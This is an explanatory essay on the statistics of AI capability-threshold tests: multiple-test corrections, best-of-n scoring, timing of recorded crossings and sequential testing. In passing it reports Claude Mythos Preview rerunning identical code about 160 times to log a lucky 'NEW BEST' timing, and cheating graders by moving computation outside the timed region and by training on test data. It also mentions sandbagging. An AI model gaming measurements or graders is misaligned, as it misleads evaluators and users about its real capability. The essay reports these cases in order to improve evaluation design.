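Anthropic cleared a model on a set of six short computational biology tasks unless it passed the lower-bound threshold on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to do so. A capable model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would fail at least one, and so be cleared by luck, 47% of the time.

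Anthropic's staff surveys are an example of a rule that needs many positive results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. It would rule out the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold. If each employee had an independent 10% chance of wrongly saying yes, nine or more would do so in about 2 of every 100,000 surveys. This estimate would not hold if most of them shared a misunderstanding.

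In the next survey, five of 16 employees said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to within three months. When Anthropic contacted the five, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the company counted the final result as zero out of 16. It doesn't describe any follow-up with the eleven who said no. Rechecking only the yes answers reduces false triggers but increases misses, as an all-tests rule does.

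### Corrections for multiple tests

Statisticians usually respond to accumulating false positives by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction would allow each of the twelve checks a false-trigger rate of about 0.4%, a twelfth of 5%. The overall rate then stays at or below 5%, however the checks are correlated.

In the invented example, this raises the trigger line from 50 to 54. A model with a true capability of exactly 50, the threshold, would then be missed 84% of the time instead of half. At a true capability of 53.4, the chance of a miss would rise from 20% to 56%.

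The Simes correction combines the p-values from several tests. A test's p-value is the chance that a safe model would score at least this high by luck, so a small one is evidence of danger. For k tests and a permitted error rate of α, Simes' rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and fires if the smallest is at most α/k, or the next is at most 2α/k, and so on up to α for the largest. Suppose α is 0.05 and three tests give p-values of 0.030, 0.032 and 0.045. Bonferroni's rule would not fire, because it requires a p-value of 0.0167 or less. Simes' rule would fire, because two of the values are below 0.0333. Simes' rule is better at detecting several moderately high scores, but it shows only that at least one of the tests has probably found something real.

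Reducing false triggers may be the wrong aim in safety testing. EMEA asks for strict control of false positives when a company wants to show that a drug works. But when many tests serve as warning flags for possible harm, it calls adjusting for the number of tests "counterproductive for considerations of safety". Older FDA guidance, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), considers adjustment appropriate for safety tests too, but adds that the Type II error (missing a real effect) "is usually of more concern".

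The difference arises because false positives harm different people. A drug trial that wrongly finds a benefit can let a company sell patients a useless drug, whereas a test that wrongly finds a dangerous capability leads the developer to add safeguards it did not need. A correction that protects the public in drug trials would therefore mainly protect the developer here, and the public would bear the risk from the additional dangerous capabilities that went undetected.

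Without a correction, a rule that makes sixty independent checks at 5% each would be almost certain to fire at least once on a series of safe models, and people would learn to ignore it. EMEA accepts that individual uncorrected flags are unreliable, and says their importance depends on what is already known about the drug. That approach suits a trigger that leads to a closer look, but the case for a correction is much stronger when the trigger halts development automatically.

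A correction can also make it harder to declare a model safe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that a model is dangerous, so they use Bonferroni and Simes corrections to limit false all-clears. In the earlier example with five capabilities and a 1% limit, the Bonferroni correction raised the number of clean runs required for each capability from 299 to 459.

A developer needs those extra runs if it makes five separate claims of absence and wants to be 95% confident that none of them is false. If it will release a model only when all five capabilities are absent, 299 runs for each are enough, because a model with one of the capabilities would have to pass the test for that capability by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. EMEA uses the same reasoning for trials in which every test must succeed. No adjustment is necessary there because the company has no opportunity to pick its most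 favourable result.

### The best of many runs

Developers often run a test many times and report the highest score. A rule based on that score fires whenever any single run reaches the line, so it has the same error rates as an any-test rule. For n independent runs with normal errors, the expected distance of the best score above the average, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

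The next table gives its value for several numbers of runs, and shows how often the best score would reach a line that a single run reaches 5% of the time.

| Runs | Expected best score above the average | Chance that the best score reaches the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 79% |
| 160 | 2.7 | over 99.9% |

Real evaluations use similar numbers of runs. Anthropic ran each automated AI-research test 30 times on Opus 4.6 and reported the highest score for most of these tests. For its virology design tests, it reported the best of five.

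The figure of 160 comes from a case Anthropic describes, in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments timing identical code, trying to get a favourable measurement. It gave most of them names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". The median time was stable at about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one measurement of 7.473 microseconds, about two standard deviations faster, as a "NEW BEST". It wrote in its notes, "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

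If errors are normal, about one measurement in 44 would be that good. In 160 measurements we should expect three or four such results, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. The best should on average be 2.7 standard deviations faster than the median, or about 7.44 microseconds. So the record was, if anything, slightly worse than luck would normally produce. This may be because timing errors are usually lopsided, since other activity on a computer can slow a program down a lot but very little can speed it up. Anthropic presented the episode as an example of the model falling short of its human researchers.

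### A crossing that reversed

Reporting best scores can also make successive models seem to cross a threshold and then fall back below it. Anthropic reports each model's best result on a test in which the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. It estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of work by a human expert, and a 300-fold speedup about forty hours.

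| Model and set-up | Best speedup | Line at 200× | Line at 300× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | 190× | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | 427× | Crossed | Crossed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | Crossed | Crossed |

Anthropic noted that Opus 4.5 was its first model to cross the 200× line. Three months later, its successor, Opus 4.6, fell short of that line with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. If Anthropic had judged each model separately and based safeguards on this test alone, Opus 4.5 would have had safeguards that Opus 4.6 lacked.

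Luck can easily cause such a reversal. If the best of 30 runs has an even chance of reaching the line, two equally capable models will receive opposite verdicts half the time. The scaffold mattered even more here. The 427× result shows that Opus 4.6 at its best was past both lines on this task, so the score of 190× was a missed crossing. Anthropic similarly wrote that the result suggested a "capability overhang" constrained by its current tools.

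The average score was more consistent. Anthropic had a separate threshold of 100× for this test, and the mean scores of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 exceeded it. Anthropic also described Opus 4.6's performance on the task as substantially higher than that of previous models, which is compatible with a lower best score if its typical runs were better.

Results on the virology test crossed the 0.80 line twice as new models were tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.845, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview then scored 0.81. A policy could prevent such reversals by treating a threshold as permanently crossed once any model triggers the rule. But every false trigger would then be permanent too, and the developer of the twelve safe models would have a 46% chance of ending up with safeguards it could never remove.

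None of this changed Anthropic's decisions about the automated research threshold. By April 2026, Anthropic no longer used these task scores to decide whether a model had crossed it, because recent models had already exceeded nearly all the lines. In July, three months after Mythos Preview's 399× result, Anthropic still judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had not crossed the threshold.

### When the best score is what matters

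One could object that testers should report a model's best score, because they want to know the most it can do. A user who needs a fast kernel can ask for thirty, time them all and keep the fastest. Averaging in the slow ones would understate what the user can get from the model.

The objection holds for real variation in performance but not for measurement noise. In the 160 reruns, the code never changed, so all the variation came from the measurement and the best time was pure luck. In the kernel test, the model writes a new program in every run, and some programs really are faster than others. One standard deviation in the rerun experiment was less than 1% of the running time, whereas 252× is 26% above the threshold, so the score almost certainly reflects the real speed of the program Opus 4.5 wrote rather than timing noise.

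Most evaluations contain both kinds of variation. Let τ be the standard deviation of real performance between runs and ν the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If both are normal and independent, the best of n scores averages E(n)√(τ² + ν²) above the mean. A share τ²/(τ² + ν²) of this excess is real, and the rest is luck. With 30 runs, τ = 4 points and ν = 3 points, the best score is on average about 10.2 points above the mean, of which 6.5 are real performance and 3.7 are luck.

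Testers can remove the luck by measuring the winning output again. They could time the fastest kernel ten more times, or give the best essay to new graders, and report the average without the original score, because the selection favoured lucky scores.

Mistakes and cheating need a separate check, because they are especially likely to produce the highest score. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, there is a 79% chance that it cheats at least once in 30 runs. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat in these tests. In one task it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data. Anthropic excluded invalid trials and had people review every trial that produced a maximum score.

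Even an honest and accurate best score depends on the number of runs. If performance is normally distributed, the expected best score rises without limit as runs are added, so testers can compare models' best scores fairly only when each model has had the same number of runs. The best score also varies more than the average. With 30 runs, the standard deviation of the best score is about half that of a single run, while that of the average is less than a fifth.

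Best scores can also hide an improvement. On a task that requires a model to write software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a best score of 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9. But Opus 4.6 was much more dependable, with a mean score well above the threshold, while the mean for Opus 4.5 was below it.

The share of runs that reach the line avoids most of these problems. It uses every run, and testers can convert it into the chance of success for any number of attempts. If 3 of 30 kernels reach 200×, the chance per run is about 10%, and a user who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one. This assumes the user can recognize the best result. Anyone can time a kernel, but a novice with ten plans for a complicated laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which one would work.

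The threshold itself can also be a maximum. In a test of biological sequence design, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts with the 75th percentile of human performers and with the best performer. The model passed the 75th percentile but not the best performer. The top human score probably includes some good luck because it is the highest of a group, while the model's luck mostly averaged out over its eight attempts. A threshold set this way is somewhat higher than the best performer's true ability, so a model could match that person's ability and still not cross it.

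## When a rising capability is first recorded as crossing

Twelve equally capable models had a 46% chance of producing at least one false trigger. Real models improve, so the rule will almost certainly trigger eventually. The important question is whether it triggers before, at or after the true crossing.

Suppose each model is d points better than the last, and each score has a fresh normal error. Let s be the standard deviation of that error, since σ will stand for the unevenness of progress further on. Call the true crossing Model 0, and suppose its capability is exactly at the threshold. Model j is then jd points above the threshold (or below it, if j is negative), and its score falls short with probability Φ(−jd/s). The rule has not fired by Model i only if every score so far has fallen short, so we multiply the chances:

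P(no trigger through Model i) = ∏ Φ(−jd/s), over all j ≤ i

P(recorded crossing at Model i) = P(no trigger through Model i − 1) × Φ(id/s)

Here are the results for a gain of 1 point per check and an error of 2 points.

| Model | Chance that its score reaches the threshold | Chance that it is the recorded crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or more before the true crossing | 2% or less | 3.0% |
| 3 before | 7% | 6.5% |
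| 2 before | 16% | 14.4% |
| 1 before | 31% | 23.5% |
| True crossing | 50% | 26.3% |
| 1 after | 69% | 18.2% |
| 2 after | 84% | 6.8% |
| 3 or more after | 93% or more | 1.3% |

About 47% of recorded crossings come before the true one, 26% at it and 26% after it. Errors are equally likely in either direction near the threshold. The model just below it has a 31% chance of scoring above it, and the model just above has the same chance of scoring below. Early crossings are more common because the weaker models are tested first, and a single score above the threshold from any of them is enough to record a crossing.

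The 47% is at the low end because it applies when Model 0 only just reaches the threshold. If Model 0 clears the threshold by half a point, the model before it is only half a point short, and the split becomes 61% early, 23% on time and 16% late.

### More frequent checks and shared error

These chances depend only on the ratio of d to s. Checking more often makes d smaller, because capability has less time to rise between checks. The error stays at 2 points in the next table.

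| Gain between checks | Early | At the true crossing | Late | Average timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 18% | 41% | 41% | 0.5 points late |
| 1 point | 47% | 26% | 26% | 0.5 points early |
| 0.5 points | 79% | 10% | 10% | 1.4 points early |
| 0.25 points | 97% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1 points early |

If capability rises by a point a month, monthly checks record the crossing about two weeks early on average, and roughly weekly checks about two months early. Teams A and B's models gained 4 points on average and their tests had errors of 4 points, the same ratio as in the top row.

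If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two successive models, the average number of false alarms (models below the threshold that score above it) is 0.4 × s/d. The 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. With s = 2 and d = 1, the average is 0.8. The chance of an early recorded crossing is lower, about 61%, because some series contain two or more false alarms.

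Frequent checks are still useful because they shorten the time a dangerous model can go untested. The problem comes from combining frequent, noisy checks with a rule that records a crossing at the first high score. A developer could average several scores instead.

It also depends on each check having an independent error. Reusing the same tasks changes the results for a gain of 1 point as follows.

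| Errors between checks | Early | At the true crossing | Late | Three or more checks late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 47% | 26% | 26% | 1% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 40% | 8% |
| Wholly shared | 31% | 19% | 50% | 16% |

Shared error makes early crossings less common and long delays much more common. If a set of tasks is 2 points too hard, the error carries over to the next check, and the rule records a crossing only when true capability has risen enough to make up the difference. When error is wholly shared, a retest at almost the same capability gives almost the same score, so extra checks have little effect. Checking four times as often raises the share of crossings recorded early from 31% to 45%.

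### Uneven progress as Brownian motion

So far every model has gained the same amount. The standard way to let progress vary is to treat it as Brownian motion with drift, named after the jittery movement of small particles in a fluid:

θ(t) = θ(0) + μt + σW(t)

μ is the drift per year. W(t) is a random term whose change over any period is normal, with a variance equal to the length of the period, and independent of everything before it. σ is therefore the standard deviation of uneven progress over one year. This is the continuous version of the earlier equation in which each model departs from the average gain.

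Let a be the distance from today's capability up to the threshold, and T the first-passage time. Without drift, a symmetry argument called the reflection principle gives the distribution of T. Take any path that reaches the threshold before time t, and flip everything after its first arrival upside down. The flipped path is exactly as likely as the original, because upward and downward movements have equal chances. So of all the paths that have reached the threshold by time t, half are above it at that moment and half are below it. The chance of having reached it is therefore twice the chance of being above it:

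P(T ≤ t) = 2[1 − Φ(a/(σ√t))]

With drift, the flipped paths are no longer as likely as the originals, and a weighting factor corrects for the difference:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μa/σ²) Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t))

Differentiating this gives the probability density of T, known as the inverse Gaussian:

f(t) = a/(σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)²/(2σ²t))

*First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (Mazzolo, 2023) traces this result to Erwin Schrödinger in 1915. The name "inverse Gaussian" is slightly misleading. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper, explains that the inverse Gaussian describes when a particle first crosses a fixed position, while the ordinary Gaussian describes where it is at a fixed time.

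T has a mean of a/μ, the time perfectly steady progress would take, and a variance of aσ²/μ³. Its standard deviation is therefore (σ/μ)√(a/μ). If the drift is 14 points a year, σ is 2 points and the threshold is 14 points away, the average wait is a year and the standard deviation is one seventh of a year, or 52 days.

The drift matters enormously. If it were zero, capability would still be certain to reach the threshold eventually, but the average wait would be infinite. In the same example, even the median wait would be about 108 years. If the drift were negative, the chance of ever reaching the threshold would be

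P(T < ∞) = e^(−2|μ|a/σ²)

With a decline of 1 point a year, a threshold 2 points above the starting level and σ = 2, the chance of ever crossing is 37%. Frontier capability is not declining, but some policies compare AI with something else that also improves, such as defenders' security, and the gap between the two can shrink. Random increases could still carry a shrinking gap over a threshold once.

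Data on crossing times alone could not confirm the Brownian model. Mazzolo constructs two other families of random processes that behave quite differently from Brownian motion before they cross but, when the drift in the formula is negative, have exactly the same distribution of first-passage times.

### Checking at intervals

The inverse Gaussian distribution describes when capability reaches the threshold, but a developer tests only occasionally. Even with perfect tests, the developer first detects capability above the threshold after the crossing, by which time it has usually risen further. The distance past the threshold at that test is the overshoot.

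For Brownian motion checked at short, regular intervals of length Δ, the average overshoot is about 0.5826σ√Δ. Raising the threshold by this amount in the continuous formula corrects for the gaps between checks. *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times* (Dieker and Lagos, 2017) gives the exact constant as −ζ(1/2)/√(2π), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Dieker and Lagos trace it through Herman Chernoff's 1965 work on sequential tests, David Siegmund's studies of overshoot in 1979 and 1985, and a 1997 paper on financial options by Broadie and colleagues. They also show that as the intervals shrink, the delay shrinks in proportion to Δ, but the overshoot only in proportion to √Δ. Halving the interval therefore halves the delay and reduces the overshoot by about 30%.

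Researchers still use the correction. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums* (2018) applies Siegmund's argument to running totals of recent observations. *Constant-Depth Quantum Barrier Option Pricing via a Static Bivariate Oracle Framework* (2026) uses the correction for contracts that take effect if a price crosses a barrier. Traders often check the price only once a day, so the continuous formula overstates the chance of a recorded crossing. The 2026 paper calls the resulting bias "entirely neutralized", but the correction leaves a smaller error that vanishes only as the checks become more frequent.

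It would be a mistake to copy the 0.5826 into an AI policy without looking at the drift. The correction works when random movement between checks is much larger than the average gain, as it is for daily share prices. AI capability is usually the other way round. In the example with a drift of 14 points a year and σ = 2, a check every two months sees an average gain of 2.3 points and a random departure of about 0.8. The correction gives an overshoot of 0.5 points. The true average is about 1.3, because when nearly every step is upward, the overshoot is roughly

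μΔ/2 + σ²/(2μ)

The 0.5826 rule would be accurate here only if the interval were much shorter than σ²/μ², which is about a week.

Irregular checks add to the delay in recording a crossing. *Asymptotics of the maximum of Brownian motion under Erlangian sampling* (Janssen and van Leeuwaarden, 2013) finds that the constant rises from 0.5826 with evenly spaced checks to 0.7071 with checks at completely random times. The increase is larger when progress is steady. The average delay then doubles from half an interval to a whole one, because a crossing is more likely to fall in a long gap between checks than in a short one.

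### An example on the ECI scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has enough history to provide realistic figures. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that set a record on release between then and June 2026.

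Those models scatter around the line by about 1.2 points. The example assumes a measurement error of 1 point and uneven progress of σ = 2 points over a year, which together would produce about that much scatter. At this pace, an error of 1 point equals 26 days of progress. For a threshold a year away, uneven progress alone gives the forecast crossing date a standard deviation of 52 days. The two sources of uncertainty are equal for a threshold about three months away, and measurement error matters more for closer thresholds.

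Suppose a developer checks every two months, close to the average gap between the record-setting models. The average gain is 2.3 points per check, more than twice the error. If the threshold can fall anywhere between two models, about 17% of recorded crossings are early, 67% are at the true crossing and 16% are late. The rule of 0.4 × s/d gives the same 17%. One noisy check per major release works fairly well here because progress is fast. If the developer also tested a snapshot every two weeks, with a fresh error each time, more than half of recorded crossings would be early.

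The error of 1 point may be too small. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the newest record-setting models are about 6 points wide, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If all of that error were independent from one score to the next, the share of crossings recorded early would rise to about 30%.

Some of the error is clearly shared across models, though. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI put o3 at about 144, Claude Opus 4.1 at about 141 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.5. By September 2026 their scores were about 147, 144 and 147. Different settings may explain part of the change for the Claude models, but o3's two older scores, from different settings, were both close to 144. With a threshold of 145, o3 would have been below it in the earlier version and above it in the later one, although the model had not changed. An upward revision of 3 points is equivalent to about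 two and a half months of progress.

The first model to cross a threshold overshoots it by more than steady progress would suggest, because models improve in uneven steps. The gains between successive record-setting models range from 0.3 to 6.0 points and average 2.2. A threshold placed at random is more likely to fall within a big step than a small one, so the first model past it scores, on average, about 1.6 points above it. The biggest step was from o1-mini to o1, at the end of 2024. o1 would have passed a threshold of 137, just above o1-mini's score, by almost 6 points, which is about five months' progress at the usual pace.

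Release dates are also uneven, with gaps ranging from 16 to 104 days. If true capability inside the companies rose smoothly between releases, the next record-setting model would have come out, on average, about 32 days after a crossing at a random moment, compared with 26 days if releases had been evenly spaced.

### Where the Brownian model fits badly

A Brownian path moves down as well as up at every scale. With a drift of 14 points a year and σ = 2, capability would fall in about one week in six. That makes little sense for AI, since a developer can keep using its previous model if the new one is worse.

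The Brownian motion model also treats every shortfall as permanent. Epoch's data give a little evidence against this. GPT-5 Pro was about 2 points below the fitted line in October 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it two months later. Epoch's own forecasts assume independent scatter around a straight line, so a score below the line is much weaker evidence about later models than it would be under Brownian motion. With only 13 models, and measurement error in every score, we can't tell from the data which assumption is better.

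Constant drift is probably the worst of the three assumptions. Before reasoning models, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year. At that pace, a threshold 14 points away takes 28 months to reach on average, compared with 12 months at the newer pace. No plausible value of σ produces a difference that large, so anyone using the formulas has to decide which trend will continue.

The trend may have changed again. Epoch's line, extended past its last data point, reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174. The line would not have reached 174 until April 2027, so a crossing of a threshold at 174 would have been recorded five months earlier than the line predicts. With the example's values, 174 is about three standard deviations above what Brownian motion predicts. Epoch changed its method in November,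 so part of the gap may come from the new calculation. The rest could be a jump, a faster trend or a lucky score, which would call for different responses.

Epoch fits its line to models that had the highest score when they came out, and a model is more likely to set a record if the error in its score is positive. This selection effect probably makes the measured frontier a little too high, although it affects the slope less if it stays about the same size over time.

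### Tests that can only understate danger

The model by Bova and colleagues allows no false positives, so its tests can only understate danger. Suppose the level of danger has risen from the threshold y* to y, and let r be the sensitivity of the tests, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of severity. The chance that some test has detected a level at or above the threshold is

P(detected) = 1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

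If danger rises by one unit per time step and r stays constant, the detection delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/r steps. With r = 0.5, the average is two steps, and 22% of crossings are still unrecorded after three. The delay is also memoryless, so if the rule has not recorded the crossing after ten steps, the expected further wait is still two steps.

This explains why quadrupling the detection rate in the paper's worked example cut the expected delay only threefold, from 1.5 steps to 0.5. The figures match sensitivities of 0.5 and 2, for which the simple formula gives delays of 2 and 0.5. In the example, the scale ends five units above the threshold, and the average leaves out undetected crossings. With the weaker tests, those are about 8% of cases, and they would have had the longest delays.

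Detection depends on where along the capability scale the tests are sensitive, as well as how sensitive they are. When Bova and colleagues move the threshold above the point where testing becomes sparse, even the developer with the better tests has a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing altogether. Concentrating tests on very severe dangers also delays detection. If tests are weak just above the threshold and strong one unit further up, the expected delay grows by about one step.

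The main version of the model assumes that a test that misses a danger in one AI system will also miss it in later ones, so only the newly relevant, harder tests add information. This assumption is equivalent to wholly shared error, and it accounts for part of the delay. If every test instead had a fresh chance of detecting the danger in each new system, the share of crossings unrecorded after three steps would fall from 22% to 5%.

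Bova and colleagues predict late triggers, while the model with symmetric errors predicts mostly early ones, at least when checks are frequent. These predictions follow from each model's assumptions about measurement error and are not findings about AI. In Bova and colleagues' model, an AI system below the threshold cannot trigger the rule, so the only possible error is delay. With symmetric errors, every system below the threshold has some chance of triggering it.

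The evidence for one-sided error is strongest for demonstrations such as working exploits, which luck rarely produces but weak elicitation or sandbagging can easily prevent. A weaker set-up can miss results like that of Claude Opus 4.6, which passed both lines on the kernel test with an experimental scaffold.

Ordinary scores fit the assumption much less well. Leaked tasks, reward hacking and the choice of tasks can make a score too high, and the scores of successive Claude models crossed thresholds on the virology and kernel tests and then fell back below them. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the estimate of danger never falls, so it could not cross a threshold and then drop back. A developer should therefore expect rules that wait for a demonstration to trigger late, and rules based on a benchmark or index to trigger either too early or too late.

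The two kinds of error can also occur together. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 2 points in the example with a gain of 1 point per check and a random error of 2 points, each crossing is recorded two checks later. The share recorded early falls from 47% to 10%, the share on time falls to 14%, and the remaining 76% are late. A bias no larger than the random error is enough to reverse the prediction, so the size of the elicitation gap matters more than the exact shape of the noise.

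### The first year above 1.5 °C

Climate scientists have measured how early a first recorded crossing can be. The Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C refers to a long-run average, usually taken over 20 years, and single years vary around it. This variation is mostly real weather, such as El Niño, because thermometers measure each year's temperature well. Relative to the long-run average, though, it acts like new measurement error each year, because one hot year does not permanently raise the years that follow.

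Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C*, found that the first single year above a given level of warming fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. This was true in the temperature record for every level they checked from 0.6 to 1.0 °C, and for 1.5 °C in every climate model they used under a scenario close to current policies. The long-run crossing is dated to the midpoint of the 20-year period, so the first year above each level came within about ten years of it.

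The simple model of steady progress gives a similar result. The climate warmed by 0.026 °C a year over the past decade. If single years vary by about 0.1 °C around the trend, the yearly gain is about a quarter of the typical variation, as in the row above for half-point gains. The first single year over the threshold should then come early about 80% of the time, by nearly three years on average.

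The actual lead for 1.5 °C looks longer. Bevacqua and colleagues report that 2024 was 1.55 °C above pre-industrial levels, averaged across several datasets. The best estimate of human-caused warming was 1.31 °C in 2023, and at the recent pace it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. The simple model gives a lead of six years or more about one time in seven, so a lead this long would be unusual but not strange. Data from Europe's Copernicus service, reported by Scientific American, show the annual figure falling back below 1.5 °C, from 1.6 °C in 2024 to 1.47 °C in 2025.

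The first year above 1.5 °C is a less reliable sign of the long-term crossing when warming is slower. Bevacqua and colleagues estimate that if warming slowed to about a fifth of its recent rate, the chance that this first year falls within the 20-year period would drop to about 50%. The same should hold for AI. If progress slows while the tests stay as noisy, a score can first cross the threshold much longer before the capability does.

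A stricter rule can record the crossing late instead of early. Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach*, looked at runs of twelve consecutive months above 1.5 °C. In climate simulations, the long-run average usually crosses the line well before the first such run. Yet a run was observed in full by June 2024, although Cannon's projections put the most likely date of the long-run crossing around 2031. Cannon considers that the crossing may come earlier than expected, or that the simulations may leave out something that warmed those months, such as the 2022 Tonga eruption or the 2020 limits on pollution from ships. An AI policy that waited for an unbroken run of high scores would also tend to trigger late, because one low score would restart the count, just as one month below 1.5 °C does under Cannon's rule.

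## Testing one model until the evidence is sufficient

More runs per model would make early and late crossings rarer, but runs take time and money, so testers want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Every test described so far had a fixed number of runs, but in practice results arrive one at a time or in batches, and testers can look at them as they arrive. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop evaluation runs early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or the interim results seem conclusive.

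### Stopping when the result looks good

In the earlier example, ruling out a 1% success rate took 299 runs without a success, or 473 runs with exactly one. Suppose testers plan 299 runs, see one success, and extend the test to 473, intending to clear the model if there are no more. Either plan by itself would wrongly clear a model with a 1% success rate about 5% of the time. Using one after the other clears it 7.6% of the time, because a model that fails the first test can still pass the second. If the testers are also willing to extend the test to 628 runs and accept two successes, the figure rises to 9.3%.

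A conventional test compares the score with the significance threshold once, at the end. Testers who stop at the first significant result are instead checking whether the score crosses the threshold at any point during testing. Such a crossing is a first-passage event, and it is more likely than the score being past the threshold at one chosen moment.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks at the data raise the error rate. When there is no real difference to find, a test with a nominal error of 5% gives at least one significant result about 14% of the time after five equally spaced looks, and 19% after ten. Ten independent tests would do so 40% of the time; the rate is lower for repeated looks at one growing set of results because they share most of their data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 37% for a hundred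 looks and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain eventually.

The habit is common and often innocent. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, recount how a psychologist later disowned her well-known finding about confident body postures. Her team had tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect each time, which she said had "seemed like saving money". In a survey they cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

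In AI testing, the rule for when to stop affects which error becomes more common. A team that stops as soon as a model looks safe will clear too many dangerous models, while a team that stops as soon as a model looks dangerous will have too many false triggers.

Testers can stop early without changing the error rates once the verdict is settled. If a rule is triggered by at least 50 passes in 100 runs, they can stop at the 50th pass or the 51st failure, because no later result can change the verdict. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, calls this a curtailed test. For a model that passes 90% of tasks, it takes about 56 runs on average instead of 100.

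### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which saves much more. It compares two specific hypotheses after every observation and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough.

Take the earlier problem of telling a model with a 45% pass rate from one with a 55% pass rate. The testers draw a new task at random for each run. After every run they calculate the likelihood ratio L, which is the chance of the results so far at 55% divided by their chance at 45%. Each pass multiplies L by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure divides it by 11/9. Therefore

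log L = log(11/9) × (passes − failures) ≈ 0.2007 × D

D is the number of passes minus the number of failures. It moves up one step after a pass and down one after a failure, so it is a random walk. The test flags the model when L first reaches an upper boundary B and clears it when L first falls to a lower boundary A.

Wald's boundaries follow from a short argument. Let α be the chance of a false trigger at 45%, and β the chance of a miss at 55%. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as likely at 55% as at 45%. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated these as equalities:

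B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α)

If both error rates are 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19. Dividing log 19 by 0.2007 gives 14.67, so the test stops once the numbers of passes and failures differ by 15.

The average length of the test follows from Wald's equation, in which the expected total of a random number of steps equals the average step times the expected number of steps. At a true rate of 45%, D falls by 0.1 per run on average. It ends at −14.67 in 95% of tests and at +14.67 in the other 5%, so its average final value is −13.2 and the test takes about 132 runs on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 268. At a true rate of 50%, the walk has no drift, and the average length is the square of the distance to the boundary, or about 215 runs.

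These figures are slightly low because D moves in whole steps and has to reach 15. The next table uses the exact boundaries.

| True pass rate | Chance of firing | Average runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.2% | 75 |
| 45% | 4.7% | 136 |
| 48% | 23% | 201 |
| 50% | 50% | 225 |
| 52% | 77% | 201 |
| 55% | 95.3% | 136 |
| 60% | 99.8% | 75 |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test at either of the two chosen rates. The number of runs varies a lot, though. It exceeds 268 about 9% of the time when the true rate is 45%, and about 29% of the time when it is 50%. A developer with a strict budget can set a maximum number of runs, but must do so in advance and allow for the effect on the error rates.

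The pass rate when testing stops is also a poor estimate of the true rate. A model with a true rate of 55% usually triggers the stopping rule during a lucky streak, so its final observed rate averages about 58%. Testers who want to publish a score as well as a verdict need to correct the observed rate or do further runs that don't affect the decision.

### Models between the two rates

The rates from 45% to 55% form an indifference zone, in which the testers accept either verdict. The stated error rates hold only for models outside this zone. A model at exactly 50% has an even chance of triggering the rule and takes the longest to test.

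The chance that Wald's test has not yet stopped shrinks exponentially as runs are added, by a result called Stein's lemma, which Coad states. In the example, even at a true rate of 50%, that chance eventually halves with every 126 further runs. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* nevertheless suggests that doctors rarely used the test because it might continue forever when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses.

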